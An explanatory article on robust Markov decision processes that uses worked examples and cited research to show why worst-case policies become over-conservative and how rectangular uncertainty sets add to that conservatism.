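# Why worst-case robust policies become overly conservative, and how rectangularity makes the conservatism worse

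## What is a robust policy, and when is it too conservative?

A robust policy is a rule for making a series of decisions that performs as well as possible under the worst plausible model of its environment. Researchers in operations research and artificial intelligence developed such policies because a planner's probabilities are usually estimated from data and may be wrong. Guarding against the worst plausible model often means performing less well in the models most likely to be true, and a policy is over-conservative when it gives up more performance than the protection is worth. Rectangularity, a common simplifying assumption, increases this loss because it lets every uncertain probability take its worst value at the same time.

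### Decisions and returns

The usual setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has states, actions, rewards, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of moving from each state to each next state under each action. A model is one complete assignment of these probabilities.

Suppose a workshop's only machine is faulty. The owner can either run it for the day, which finishes an order worth 2, or stop it for a repair, which earns nothing that day. Either way, the machine will be sound or wrecked by the end of the day, but a repair makes it more likely to be sound. From then on, a sound machine earns 1 a day and a wrecked one earns nothing.

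A policy says which action to take, possibly at random. It is stationary if it looks only at the current state, whereas a general policy may use the whole history. The usual measure of a policy $\pi$ in a model $P$ is its discounted expected return,

$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, somewhere below 1, shrinks later rewards. One can read $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the whole process stops at any given step. With $\gamma=0.9$, an income of 1 a day for ever is worth $1+0.9+0.81+\dots=10$. So a sound machine is worth 10 and a wrecked one 0.

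If the owner knew the transition probabilities, computing the best policy would be routine, but usually the owner has only a record of past outcomes. Suppose that 16 of 20 machines run in this condition lasted the day without failing. The nominal model, which is the single best estimate, then puts the probability at 0.8. But if the true probability were only 0.6, a record at least that good would still occur about one time in twenty. Say the owner regards anything from 0.6 to 0.9 as plausible. Repairs have a longer record, with 190 successes in 200, so their estimate is 0.95 and the plausible range is narrower, from 0.9 to 0.98.

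Errors of this size can matter a good deal. Nilim and El Ghaoui warn in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* that the best policy is often quite sensitive to the transition probabilities. Iyengar (2002) writes in *Robust dynamic programming* that practitioners at the time treated the estimate as the truth, which risked a serious drop in performance.

### Ignorance and chance

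The workshop faces two sorts of uncertainty. The owner does not know whether the probability of coming through is 0.6 or 0.8, and more records would help. Even if the owner knew it was exactly 0.8, the workshop would still lose one machine in five, however much data it had. The standard names, which Rigter (2022) uses in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, are epistemic uncertainty for ignorance about the model and aleatoric uncertainty for chance within it.

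The robust objective protects against uncertainty about the probabilities, but it is neutral about the risk that remains once they are fixed. With the probability fixed at 0.8, running the machine returns 11 (2 now, plus 0.9 times 10) in four cases out of five and 2 in the fifth. The average is 9.2, so under the robust criterion this gamble is as good as a certain 9.2. Rigter finds this natural when a policy runs many times, because good and bad runs average out. Someone who will run the policy only once and cannot tolerate the bad outcome needs a risk-sensitive objective, which penalises the spread of outcomes.

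### The robust problem

The owner's plausible models together form the uncertainty set, $\mathcal{U}$. The robust problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{U}}\;R(\pi,P).$$

The inner minimum is a policy's worst-case value, its lowest expected return across the models in the set. A robust policy maximizes this value.

People often picture this as a game between the decision maker and an imagined opponent, nature. The decision maker commits to a policy, and nature then picks the model in $\mathcal{U}$ under which that policy performs worst. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, points out that the policy may react to events as they unfold, while nature picks one model at the start and keeps it. The opponent is a way of describing a minimum and doesn't require believing that the world is hostile.

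The formula contains no probabilities over models. A model is either in the set or out of it, and one at the edge counts as much as the nominal one. The robust approach can therefore be used when nobody knows how likely each model is, but its objective does not use that information when it is available.

### Rectangular sets

How much harm nature can do depends on the shape of $\mathcal{U}$ as well as its size. Think of a model as a table with one row of probabilities for each pair of a state and an action. The set is sa-rectangular if nature may fill in each row without regard to the others. Formally, it is a Cartesian product over state-action pairs,

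$$\mathcal{U}=\prod_{(s,a)}\mathcal{U}_{s,a},$$

where $\mathcal{U}_{s,a}$ holds the plausible rows for action $a$ in state $s$. The set is s-rectangular if it is a product over states only,

$$\mathcal{U}=\prod_{s}\mathcal{U}_{s},$$

so that the rows of a single state may constrain one another while different states stay independent. Every sa-rectangular set is also s-rectangular. The name comes from the ordinary rectangle, in which the value of one coordinate places no limit on the other. Grand-Clément gives a handy test for s-rectangularity: take any two models in the set, use the first for some states and the second for the rest, and check that the mixture is still in the set. If some mixture falls outside, the states constrain one another and the set is coupled.

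*Robust Markov Decision Processes*, by Suilen, Badings and colleagues, illustrates the definitions with a three-state problem that has three unknown probabilities. The first two are for different actions in the same state, and the third is for an action in another state. If each can independently take any value between 0.1 and 0.9, the uncertainty set is sa-rectangular. If the second must be twice the first, with the first between 0.1 and 0.4, the set is still s-rectangular because the constraint only links actions in the same state. If the third must also equal the first, the constraints link different states and the set is coupled.

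Links between actions in the same state can change which policy is best. In another example from Suilen and colleagues, two actions each lead to a prize of 50 or 100. An unknown $x$ between 0.1 and 0.9 is the probability of the small prize under one action and of the large prize under the other. If nature may set $x$ after seeing the agent's action, it can reduce the expected prize to 55 whichever action the agent took. If nature must set $x$ before the agent acts, an agent that chooses between the actions by tossing a fair coin expects 75 whatever $x$ is. This is why the best policy for an s-rectangular set may have to randomise, while an sa-rectangular set always has a deterministic best policy.

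### The robust Bellman equation

Rectangularity is popular mainly for computational reasons: it lets a planner solve the problem one state at a time. For an sa-rectangular set (closed, so that the minimum exists), the best worst-case value $v(s)$ from each state $s$ satisfies the robust Bellman equation,

$$v(s)=\max_{a}\;\min_{p\in\mathcal{U}_{s,a}}\;\sum_{s'}p(s')\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,v(s')\big].$$

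For each action, nature picks the row $p$ that gives the lowest sum of immediate reward and discounted future value, and the decision maker then takes the action whose lowest sum is highest. Without the minimum, this is the ordinary Bellman equation for a known model. To solve the robust equation, an algorithm starts from any guess at the values and repeatedly applies the right-hand side. Each pass multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$. For an s-rectangular set, the maximum runs over random mixtures of actions, and nature picks all of a state's rows together.

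When we update the value of the faulty machine, the next state is worth either 10 or, if the machine is wrecked, 0. Nature therefore shifts as much probability to the wreck as the range allows.

| Action | Value in the nominal model | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|
| Run | 2 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 10) = 9.2 | 2 + 0.9 × (0.6 × 10) = 7.4 |
| Repair | 0 + 0.9 × (0.95 × 10) = 8.55 | 0 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 10) = 8.1 |

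The new value of the faulty state is 8.1, the larger of the two worst cases, and the robust policy is to repair. A planner who trusted the nominal model would run the machine.

### What the guarantee promises

In return for this caution the owner gets a guarantee. Suppose the method that turns records into an uncertainty set produces one that contains the true model with probability at least 95%. Whenever it does, the true model is one of those over which nature took the minimum, so the policy's return there cannot be below that minimum. Write $P_0$ for the true model, $\hat\pi$ for the robust policy and $\hat z$ for its worst-case value. Then

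$$\Pr\big[R(\hat\pi,P_0)\ge\hat z\big]\;\ge\;\Pr\big[P_0\in\mathcal{U}\big]\;\ge\;0.95.$$

In *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010), Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem derive a confidence region from an observed history and then find the policy with the highest worst-case performance over that region.

The 95% is the share of possible data records that would lead to a valid bound. The bound is on the expected return, so a single run can still end far below it. The first inequality holds in only one direction, because the bound can be valid even when the set misses the true model. Suppose the true chance of getting through a day's running is 0.3, well outside the owner's range. An owner who repairs still expects at least 8.1, as long as the range for repairs is right. Such harmless misses push the real confidence above the stated 95%, sometimes far above. How the analyst constructs the set from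 data therefore has a large effect on how pessimistic the result is.

### Where the ideas came from

Satia and Lave studied the worst-case formulation as early as 1973, in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*. They treated the problem both as a game against an opponent and in a Bayesian way, with beliefs over the unknown probabilities. Their sets were of the type now called sa-rectangular. The modern theory dates from 2005, when Iyengar published results that overlapped with those Nilim and El Ghaoui reached independently in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. Iyengar took the word "rectangularity" from the economists Epstein and Schneider, and already warned that the assumption does not suit every problem. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (journal version 2013), Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem named s-rectangular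 sets and proved that with general sets the best policy may have to depend on past states and actions.

### Three complaints in one word

People who call a robust method "conservative" may be making any of three complaints, and fixing one may not fix the others.

A robust policy can be too conservative in three senses. First, its guarantee can be loose, meaning that the certified value is far below what the policy really earns. Suilen and colleagues describe the worst-case value as a lower bound, and a lower bound can be correct but nearly useless. Second, the policy can earn less in the nominal or the true model than some other policy would. Rigter objects that robust optimisation may sacrifice performance in the vast majority of cases to do better in a highly unlikely one. Third, the policy can avoid useful actions. For example, a robot will not cross a room, or an owner never runs a faulty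 machine.

A loose guarantee can occur without the other two. Suppose the workshop cannot get a repair, and the only alternative to running the machine is to sell it for 5. Running is worth at least 7.4 in every plausible model, so the robust and nominal policies agree, and the owner neither loses nor avoids anything by using the robust one. The certificate is still only 7.4, while the nominal return is 9.2. This gap does harm only if somebody later relies on the certificate for another decision, for example by turning down a venture that needs 8 to break even.

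When repair is available again, the guarantee is fairly tight, with a certified return of 8.1 and a return of 8.55 in the nominal model. The problem is now lost return, because running the machine would earn 9.2 in that model, 0.65 more than repairing it. Whether the owner actually loses anything depends on the machine's true chance of surviving if it is run, which nobody knows. If repairs succeed 95% of the time, running is better only when that chance exceeds about 0.73. A comparison of returns therefore has to state which model it uses.

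A robust policy that avoids an action usually loses return, but not always. If a subsidy of 0.65 made repairing exactly as good as running in the nominal model, the robust owner would still refuse to run the machine but would lose no return in that model. Sometimes a robust policy is chosen because it avoids certain actions. Rigter suggests that passengers and regulators would find a self-driving car more convincing if its designers had made it cautious even in unlikely situations, though this would make it slower or less versatile.

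Whether the owner's repair is too conservative depends on how much return it gives up for protection. Repairing lowers the return by 0.65 in the nominal model and raises it by 0.7 in the worst one, from 7.4 to 8.1. If those were the only two possible models, the worst one would need a probability of about 48% for repairing to break even on average. Repairing is therefore too conservative for an owner who thinks the probability is closer to 5% and who can survive the loss of a machine.

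## Why does maximising the worst-case expected value favour timid policies?

In the workshop, the robust policy lost about as much in the nominal model as it gained in the worst one, but the robust objective doesn't require the loss and gain to be similar. Suppose a planner has two policies and two plausible models.

| Policy | Return in model A | Return in model B | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|
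| Safe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bold | 10 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The robust planner chooses the safe policy, giving up 9 in model A to gain 0.1 in model B. It would make the same choice if the bold policy returned ten million in A, because it scores each policy only by its return in that policy's worst model.

The likelihood of A makes no difference either. If A has probability $q$, the bold policy earns $0.9+9.1q$ on average, so it beats the safe policy whenever $q$ is above about 1.1%. A planner who maximises the worst-case value still chooses the safe policy, even if she is 98% sure of model A. Randomising doesn't help. Taking the bold policy with probability 1% would add 0.09 in A and subtract 0.001 in B, and the robust planner rejects it because of the loss in B.

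The robust planner chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected value, so it would choose the bold policy if that policy returned 1.1 in B. A policy's worst case tends to be better when its return depends little on poorly known probabilities. In the workshop, the worst plausible success rate is only 0.05 below the estimate for repairs, which have the longer record, but 0.2 below it for running the machine. The planner uses only the lower end of each range, so uncertainty about a rarely tried action greatly reduces its worst-case value, and the chance that it might do better than estimated does not offset this.

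Xu and Mannor raised this complaint in 2006 in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, and believed they were the first to address it for robust MDPs. They point out that if the estimate is close to the truth, a policy's nominal return is good evidence of what it will earn, but worst-case planning ignores it. They warn that the resulting policy may be mediocre in every plausible model, and that insisting on the best possible worst case can cut the nominal return dramatically when giving up a little on both might have produced a good balance. Their method computes the whole range of such compromises.

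Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) give a more extreme example in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. They study how to train agents in simulated environments when the designer has left some details open. One policy earns 0 in both of two environments, and another earns 100 in the first and −1 in the second, where neither policy can succeed. Maximin, the rule of maximising the minimum, picks the policy that earns 0 in both. This saves one point in the second environment but gives up success in the first. Dennis and colleagues prefer to minimise regret, which avoids this mistake.

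Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, seek a compromise between optimistic and pessimistic views of the unknown parameters. Under a percentile criterion, the planner maximises the return that a policy reaches with a stated probability, say 95%. If model B has a probability of 3%, the bold policy reaches 10 with probability 97%, and the planner chooses it. If B has a probability of 6%, the bold policy's return at the 95% level is only 0.9, so the planner chooses the safe one. This criterion takes into account how likely each model is, but the planner has to supply those probabilities. Delage and Mannor also found that some versions of the problem can be solved efficiently, while others are highly intractable.

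### When one model is hopeless for every policy

If we add a model C in which every policy earns 0, the safe and bold policies both have a worst-case value of 0, and so does a useless policy that earns 0 in all three models. All three policies therefore meet the definition of a robust policy. Model C gives the planner no reason to prefer one policy to another, yet once it is included, the worst-case value no longer reflects how the policies differ in the other two models.

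*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens. In its smallest example, an agent starts in a state that gives no reward and wants to reach one that gives a reward of 1 per step. One action gets it there with an unknown probability $\xi$ between 0 and 0.5, and the other with probability $2\xi$. If $\xi=0$, the agent never leaves, so every policy has a worst-case value of 0 and is robust. For any other $\xi$, the second action is strictly better. At $\xi=0.5$, with a discount factor of 0.9, always using the second action returns about 6.2, and always using the first returns 4.5.

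In practice, the choice can then depend on the order in which the actions are listed. Abate and colleagues tested PRISM, a popular program for analysing MDPs, on a grid where an agent tries to reach a goal in as few steps as possible but sometimes slips and stays put. The agent has two ways of moving in each direction. One has a fixed probability of slipping, and the other has an uncertain probability that is at most that high, so the second is never worse and may be better. Their worst cases are identical, and PRISM mostly kept whichever action was listed first. On a grid of 100 states, it chose the better action in 90% of states when the researchers listed that action first, and in 22% when they listed it last.

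Abate and colleagues propose breaking ties between robust policies by choosing one that no other policy dominates. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every model and strictly better in at least one. They prove that a robust policy that is undominated always exists for s-rectangular sets. A second run of the calculation, restricted to the tied policies and using the best-case model instead of the worst, is often enough to find one. On the PRISM grids, this led to the better action in every state and less than doubled the running time.

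Adding model C to the set reverses the planner's decision, even though every policy earns the same in C. Without C there is no tie, and the planner chooses the safe policy. With C, all policies tie in the worst case, and the second run picks the bold policy because its best case is 10. The tie-break also requires an exact tie, so if the safe policy earned 0.001 in C, it would win outright. Abate and colleagues leave for future work the policies that are only close to optimal in the worst case.

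Hopeless models also interfere with training. Dennis and colleagues describe a method in which an opponent designs mazes to make an agent's reward as low as possible. The surest way to do that is to make the goal unreachable. All policies then do equally badly, so the agent learns nothing from the maze about how to solve solvable ones.

### The edge of the set decides

Adding models to the uncertainty set can never raise the worst-case value. For any policy, the minimum over a larger set is at most the minimum over a smaller one inside it, so if $\mathcal{U}\subseteq\mathcal{U}'$, then

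$$\max_{\pi}\min_{P\in\mathcal{U}'}R(\pi,P)\;\le\;\max_{\pi}\min_{P\in\mathcal{U}}R(\pi,P).$$

The chosen policy is less predictable. Suppose the planner adds one model at a time, and that in another model, D, the safe policy earns 0.2 and the bold one earns 0.5.

| Models in the set | Safe: worst case | Bold: worst case | Robust choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | Bold |
| A, B | 1 | 0.9 | Safe |
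| A, B, D | 0.2 | 0.5 | Bold |
| A, B, D, C | 0 | 0 | Either |

The guarantee falls at every step, from 10 to 1 to 0.5 to 0, while the choice switches back and forth between the safe and bold policies. So a planner who enlarges the set of models as a precaution does not necessarily get a more cautious policy. On the other hand, adding a thousand models in which the safe policy returns 1 and the bold one returns 10 would change nothing in the table from the second row on.

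The same is true of continuous ranges, because the sum that nature minimises is linear in the probabilities and so is lowest at one end of an interval. For the faulty machine that end was 0.6, and the owner chose to repair. With the range for repairs unchanged, the owner would run the machine if the lower end were above about 0.68. The records do little to settle where the lower end should be, since at least 16 successes in 20 would occur about 12% of the time if the true probability were 0.65 and about 24% of the time if it were 0.7. Whether the owner counts 0.65 as plausible is largely a matter of convention, and it determines whether the machine ever runs. Xu and Mannor also object that the merit of a robust solution depends heavily on the exact uncertainty set, which people often choose by some ad hoc criterion.

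In *A Robust Approach to Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*, Paschalidis and Kang measured the effect in a pricing problem. A network operator sets the fee for each new connection, and demand falls as the fee rises. The operator knows only that the base level of demand lies between 50 and 70.

| Base demand treated as plausible | Worst-case revenue | Fee when the network is empty |
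|---|---|---|
| 50 to 70 | 117.48 | 5.43 |
| 55 to 65 | 137.07 | 6.00 |
| 60 only | 157.28 | 6.57 |

At any sensible fee, weaker demand brings in less revenue. The robust operator therefore prices for the weakest market in the set, and the upper end of the interval has no effect on the fee. Halving the interval raises the guaranteed revenue by about 17%, but the guarantee no longer holds across the full interval. When Paschalidis and Kang drew 1,000 demand levels evenly from the full interval, the policy designed for the narrower one earned less than its guaranteed 137.07 in 247 of them. They suggest weighing this trade-off when choosing the width.

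### The case for maximin

Most of these complaints depend on knowing roughly how likely each model is, but the maximin rule gives its guarantee without that knowledge. Rigter links the rule to the Knightian view of uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, that some uncertainties cannot be expressed as probabilities. A planner facing such uncertainty has no basis for averaging over the models.

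Maximising the average can also go wrong. In a second example from Dennis and colleagues, one policy earns 75 in every environment, which is enough to count as success. Five others each average 80 when all environments are equally likely, so a planner who maximises the average picks one of them, although only the first policy is sure to succeed.

This defence is stronger the less the planner knows. To reject the safe policy in the first table, the planner needs to believe only that model A has a probability above 1.1%, and most people who call a model plausible know enough to say that. In the workshop, the break-even probability was about 48%, so an owner with no firm view of the odds has a much better reason to be cautious.

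### What the maximin axioms justify

Economists have tried to justify the rule from more basic principles. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, start from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and another holds 100 black and red balls in an unknown mix. A bet pays $100 for correctly naming the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. People typically don't care which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on the urn with the known mix.

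No single probability explains this, because a person who prefers the known urn for both colours would have to think that black and red each have less than an even chance in the unknown urn. A set of probabilities can explain it. For example, someone who thinks the share of black balls could be anything from 40% to 60%, and who values each bet at its lowest chance of winning, values both bets on the unknown urn at 40% and both bets on the known urn at 50%.

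Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem is about preferences over acts. An act assigns an outcome, or a lottery over outcomes, to each way the world might be. One can treat a policy as an act and each model as a way the world might be. Four of their six axioms are common: the person can rank any two acts consistently, the ranking has no sudden jumps, an act that is at least as good whatever the world is like is at least as good overall, and the person isn't indifferent between all acts.

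The other two axioms do the distinctive work:

- **Certainty-independence.** If a person prefers one act to another, mixing both in the same proportion with the same constant act does not reverse the preference. The classical independence axiom requires this for mixtures with any act. Gilboa and Schmeidler object that it ignores hedging, since a third act might make up for the weaknesses of one of the two and not the other.
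- **Uncertainty aversion.** If a person is indifferent between two acts, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. With the unknown urn, tossing a fair coin to choose the colour gives exactly an even chance of winning, whatever the urn contains.

A person's preferences satisfy the axioms exactly when there are a utility function $u$, which is not constant, and a closed, convex set $C$ of probability distributions such that

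$$f\succsim g\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\min_{p\in C}\mathbb{E}_p[u(f)]\;\ge\;\min_{p\in C}\mathbb{E}_p[u(g)],$$

where $f\succsim g$ means that the person likes act $f$ at least as much as act $g$. The preferences then determine $C$ uniquely.

This supports the form of the robust objective but barely constrains the size of the set $C$. The robust objective corresponds to a $C$ that contains every possible distribution over the plausible models, including the one that puts all its weight on B. Smaller sets also satisfy the axioms. If $C$ contains only distributions that give B a probability of at most one half, the bold policy is worth at least 5.45 and easily beats the safe one. If $C$ contains a single distribution, the rule becomes ordinary expected utility, so a planner who averages over the models also satisfies all six axioms.

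The axioms also provide no method for building the set from data. Gilboa explains for Serious Science that people who satisfy them behave as if they had a set of probabilities and looked at the minimum expected utility. That set describes their preferences, whereas an engineer starts with a set built from records. The theorem gives no reason to think that a 95% confidence region is the right set. Gilboa and Schmeidler also offer a second reading, in which $C$ is the set of possible distributions in a statistical problem and their rule becomes Abraham Wald's minimax criterion. That is closer to a robust MDP, but somebody still has to decide which distributions are possible.

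Alon and Schmeidler (2014), in *Purely subjective Maxmin Expected Utility*, note that the original approach behind the theorem also assumes that objective probabilities exist and that people maximise expected utility when they face known risks. These assumptions will probably not bother someone who already accepts expected return as the measure within each model.

Later work by Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2008), *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, helps to show how far a maximin choice can be justified to others. They call a decision objectively rational if the person making it can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if nobody can convince that person that it is wrong. In their model, an option meets the objective standard if its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's under every probability distribution in the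 set. The subjective standard compares only the options' minimum expected utilities. The better action on the PRISM grid meets the objective standard because it is never worse than the alternative. Choosing the safe policy over the bold one meets only the subjective standard, so nobody can prove the cautious planner wrong, but the planner has no argument that a colleague who prefers the bold policy would have to accept.

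## Why does rectangularity make the worst case worse?

The planner in the last section found every model in her table plausible, but a planner who uses a rectangular set may be guarding against models she has already ruled out. If her plausible models link one state to another, a method that works only with rectangular sets has to replace her set with a larger one, and the worst case can then come from the added models.

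The usual replacement is the rectangular relaxation, the smallest rectangular set that contains the coupled one. To build the s-rectangular version, list for each state all the transition probabilities that some plausible model gives it, and then allow every combination of entries from the lists. In symbols,

$$\mathrm{Rec}_s(\mathcal{U})=\prod_s\{P(s):P\in\mathcal{U}\},$$

where $P(s)$ is the part of model $P$ that concerns state $s$. The sa-rectangular relaxation, $\mathrm{Rec}_{sa}(\mathcal{U})$, keeps a separate list for each state-action pair and so allows still more combinations. Since adding models can never raise a worst-case value, every policy $\pi$ satisfies

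$$\min_{P\in\mathrm{Rec}_{sa}(\mathcal{U})}R(\pi,P)\;\le\;\min_{P\in\mathrm{Rec}_{s}(\mathcal{U})}R(\pi,P)\;\le\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{U}}R(\pi,P).$$

A guarantee computed from the relaxation is therefore still valid whenever $\mathcal{U}$ contains the true model, but it may be much too low.

Analysts can replace a coupled set with its rectangular relaxation without noticing. The robust Bellman equation takes its minimum in one state at a time, so it uses only the separate lists. Grand-Clément's *Robust Markov Decision Processes* explains that a coupled set and its relaxation lead to the same equation. Someone who builds a coupled set and then runs standard robust value iteration on it therefore gets the answer for the relaxation.

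### States that offset each other

Suppose a boat is due at one landing today and another tomorrow. It can dock at the first only in a west wind and at the second only in an east wind, and each successful docking earns a reward of 1. Each day the wind blows from the west with probability $p$ and otherwise from the east. The skipper knows only that $p$ is between 0.2 and 0.8.

The two calls succeed with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, so, ignoring discounting, the route is worth $p+(1-p)=1$ for every $p$. The skipper therefore knows exactly what the route is worth despite being very unsure about the wind.

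The rectangular relaxation keeps the range from 0.2 to 0.8 for each landing but drops the link between them. Nature can then set both success probabilities to 0.2, which makes the route worth $0.2+0.2=0.4$. This requires a west wind to have a probability of 20% on the day the boat needs one and 80% on the day it needs an east wind, which no single value of $p$ allows.

If somebody offers the skipper a sure 0.7 to stay in port, a planner using the relaxation accepts, because the worst-case value it computes for sailing is only 0.4. Sailing is worth 1 in every plausible model, so she loses 0.3 by staying, whichever of those models is correct.

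Choosing the sure 0.7 is a worse mistake than choosing the safe policy in the last section, which did slightly better in one plausible model. The sure 0.7 is worse than the route in every model the skipper believes in. It is therefore also worse on average, whatever probabilities she gives those models, so by her own beliefs she should refuse it.

The loss depends on how much the states offset each other. If the reward at the second landing is only 0.5, the route is worth $p+0.5(1-p)$, which is at least 0.6, but the relaxation's worst case is $0.2+0.1=0.3$. The loss also grows with the number of trips. Ten trips on the original route are worth 10 in every plausible model, but only 4 in the relaxation's worst case.

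Ignoring a link can also stop a planner from hedging. In an example from Grand-Clément, a one-step problem starts in either of two states with equal probability, and the same unknown $p$ between 0 and 1 affects both. In the first state, the better action earns $1-p$ on average. In the second, the planner can decline a bet and earn nothing, or accept it and earn $2p-1$ on average.

With a rectangular set, nature sets $p=1$ in the first state and $p=0$ in the second. The first state then earns nothing and the bet loses 1, so the planner declines the bet and the guarantee is 0. But the bet does well when the first state does badly. Suppose she accepts it half the time. Her average return is

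$$\tfrac12(1-p)+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12(2p-1)=\tfrac14,$$

whatever $p$ is. Always declining the bet, by contrast, has a worst-case value of 0 even in the coupled set, because $p$ may be 1. The relaxation has therefore led to a worse policy as well as a lower guarantee.

### When the relaxation costs nothing

Now suppose that both landings need a west wind. Each call succeeds with probability $p$, so the route is worth $2p$ and its worst-case value is 0.4. The relaxation also gives 0.4, because the model with both probabilities at 0.2 is now plausible. A skipper who prefers the sure 0.7 is showing ordinary maximin caution, which rectangularity has not increased.

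The states are as tightly linked as before, and the two coupled sets have the same rectangular relaxation. A rectangular method therefore returns 0.4 in both cases, although the true worst-case value is 1 in the first and 0.4 in the second.

What matters is whether one plausible model is worst in every state at once. To state this exactly, fix a stationary policy $\pi$ and let $v(s)$ be its worst-case value from state $s$ over the s-rectangular relaxation. For a closed set $\mathcal{U}$, the relaxation costs this policy nothing exactly when some single model $P$ in $\mathcal{U}$ makes

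$$\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,v(s')\big]$$

as low as any model in $\mathcal{U}$ can make it, in every state that the policy can reach under $P$. If there is such a model, the policy's return in it equals the relaxation's worst-case value, so the two minima agree. If there isn't, every plausible model is better than the worst in at least one state that the policy reaches, and the relaxation's guarantee is too low.

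The condition depends on the rewards as well as on the uncertainty set. Changing only the second landing's requirement, from an east wind to a west wind, removed the loss. Grand-Clément also finds that a set meets the condition for every choice of rewards exactly when its convex hull (the set together with all weighted averages of its models) is s-rectangular.

A set can meet that test without being rectangular. Suppose the pair of unknown probabilities in two different states can be (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) or (0.5, 0.5). The set isn't rectangular, because it contains (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0) but not (0.5, 0). Adding the missing combinations doesn't lower the worst case, because they are averages of the four corners, and an average is never worse than all the models that went into it. But if a link rules out one of the corners, some choice of rewards will make the relaxation too pessimistic.

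Transition probabilities in different states are often linked because they depend on the same cause. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, give the example of two states with the same unknown transition probabilities. The rectangular relaxation lets these probabilities differ between the two states. Goyal and Grand-Clement argue that rectangular sets can be very conservative when common factors drive the transitions, and they propose a coupled set built from such factors.

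A shared cause does not always make the relaxation too pessimistic. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, the worst transition probabilities are those that lead to the least valuable next states, and these are the same for both states in the example. Grand-Clément proves this more generally. Suppose each row of transition probabilities is a fixed mixture of several unknown factors, nature can choose each factor separately, and rewards do not depend on the next state. Then every stationary policy has the same worst-case value over the coupled set and its sa-rectangular relaxation.

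In Goyal and Grand-Clement's experiments, a factor-based policy did better than a policy from an s-rectangular set, both in the worst case and in the nominal model. At least part of this advantage must come from the two sets allowing different errors in individual states. The links alone cannot explain it, because relaxing the factor-based set would have left every worst-case value unchanged. The theorem does not cover the boat, because its reward depends on how the wind turns out.

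The relaxation is also appropriate if the model can change over time. Grand-Clément shows that if nature may choose a new model from $\mathcal{U}$ at every step, after seeing the current state, a stationary policy's worst-case value equals its worst-case value over the s-rectangular relaxation. If nature also sees the action before choosing, it equals the value over the sa-rectangular relaxation. For the skipper, $p$ could then be 0.2 today and 0.8 tomorrow. The route really could be worth only 0.4, so taking the sure 0.7 would no longer be a mistake by her own beliefs.

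### Errors that partly cancel

A rectangular set can be too conservative even when the errors in different states are independent. Independence means that knowing the error in one state doesn't help predict the error in another, but it also makes it very unlikely that a large number of errors will all be bad at once. A rectangular set still includes the case where every error is as bad as possible.

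A planner has a policy that visits each of 100 states once and may succeed or fail in each. She estimates every success probability at 0.5, with a standard error of 0.05, and the estimation errors are independent and roughly normal. She expects 50 successes. How far below 50 could the true expected number be?

One approach gives each probability its own 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors, or 0.098, on either side of 0.5. Together these intervals form a box, which is a rectangular set. In the worst case, all 100 probabilities are at the bottom of their intervals, which lowers their total by 9.8.

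This box contains all 100 true probabilities only about 0.6% of the time, since $0.95^{100}\approx0.006$. To raise that to 95%, the planner has to widen each interval to about 3.48 standard errors. The allowance for error then rises to 17.4.

She could instead use a joint 95% ellipsoid, which limits the sum of the squared errors:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{100}\Big(\frac{p_i-0.5}{0.05}\Big)^2\le 124.3.$$

A large error in one state now leaves less room for errors in the others. The total is lowest when every probability falls by about 0.056, which gives an allowance of 5.6.

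Finally, she could calculate an interval for the total itself. The variances of independent errors add up, so the standard error of the total is $0.05\times\sqrt{100}=0.5$. Its 95% interval extends only 0.98 on either side of 50.

| How the planner allows for error | Reduction in each probability | Reduction in expected successes | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate 95% intervals | 0.098 | 9.8 | 40.2 |
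| Intervals with 95% joint coverage | 0.174 | 17.4 | 32.6 |
| Joint 95% ellipsoid | 0.056 | 5.6 | 44.4 |
| 95% interval for the total | 0.0098 | 0.98 | 49.0 |

These bounds are for the expected number of successes. The number in a single run would typically vary by about 5 through chance alone, and the robust objective does not account for this variation.

The box gives such a low bound because it adds up 100 worst-case errors, while independent errors partly cancel, since some of the planner's estimates will be too high and others too low. A shortfall of 9.8 is practically impossible because it would be almost 20 standard errors of the total. The first box's bound on the total is therefore almost certain to hold, even though the box hardly ever contains the true model.

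The box's allowance grows in proportion to the number of states $n$, while the uncertainty in the total grows only in proportion to $\sqrt n$. For 10,000 states with the same standard errors, the box allows for a shortfall of 980, the ellipsoid for about 506, and the total's own interval for 9.8. The ellipsoid also becomes very conservative because it has to cover every weighted sum of the errors at once, whereas the interval for the total covers only one. A planner may need that wider protection when she compares many policies, because each policy weights the errors differently.

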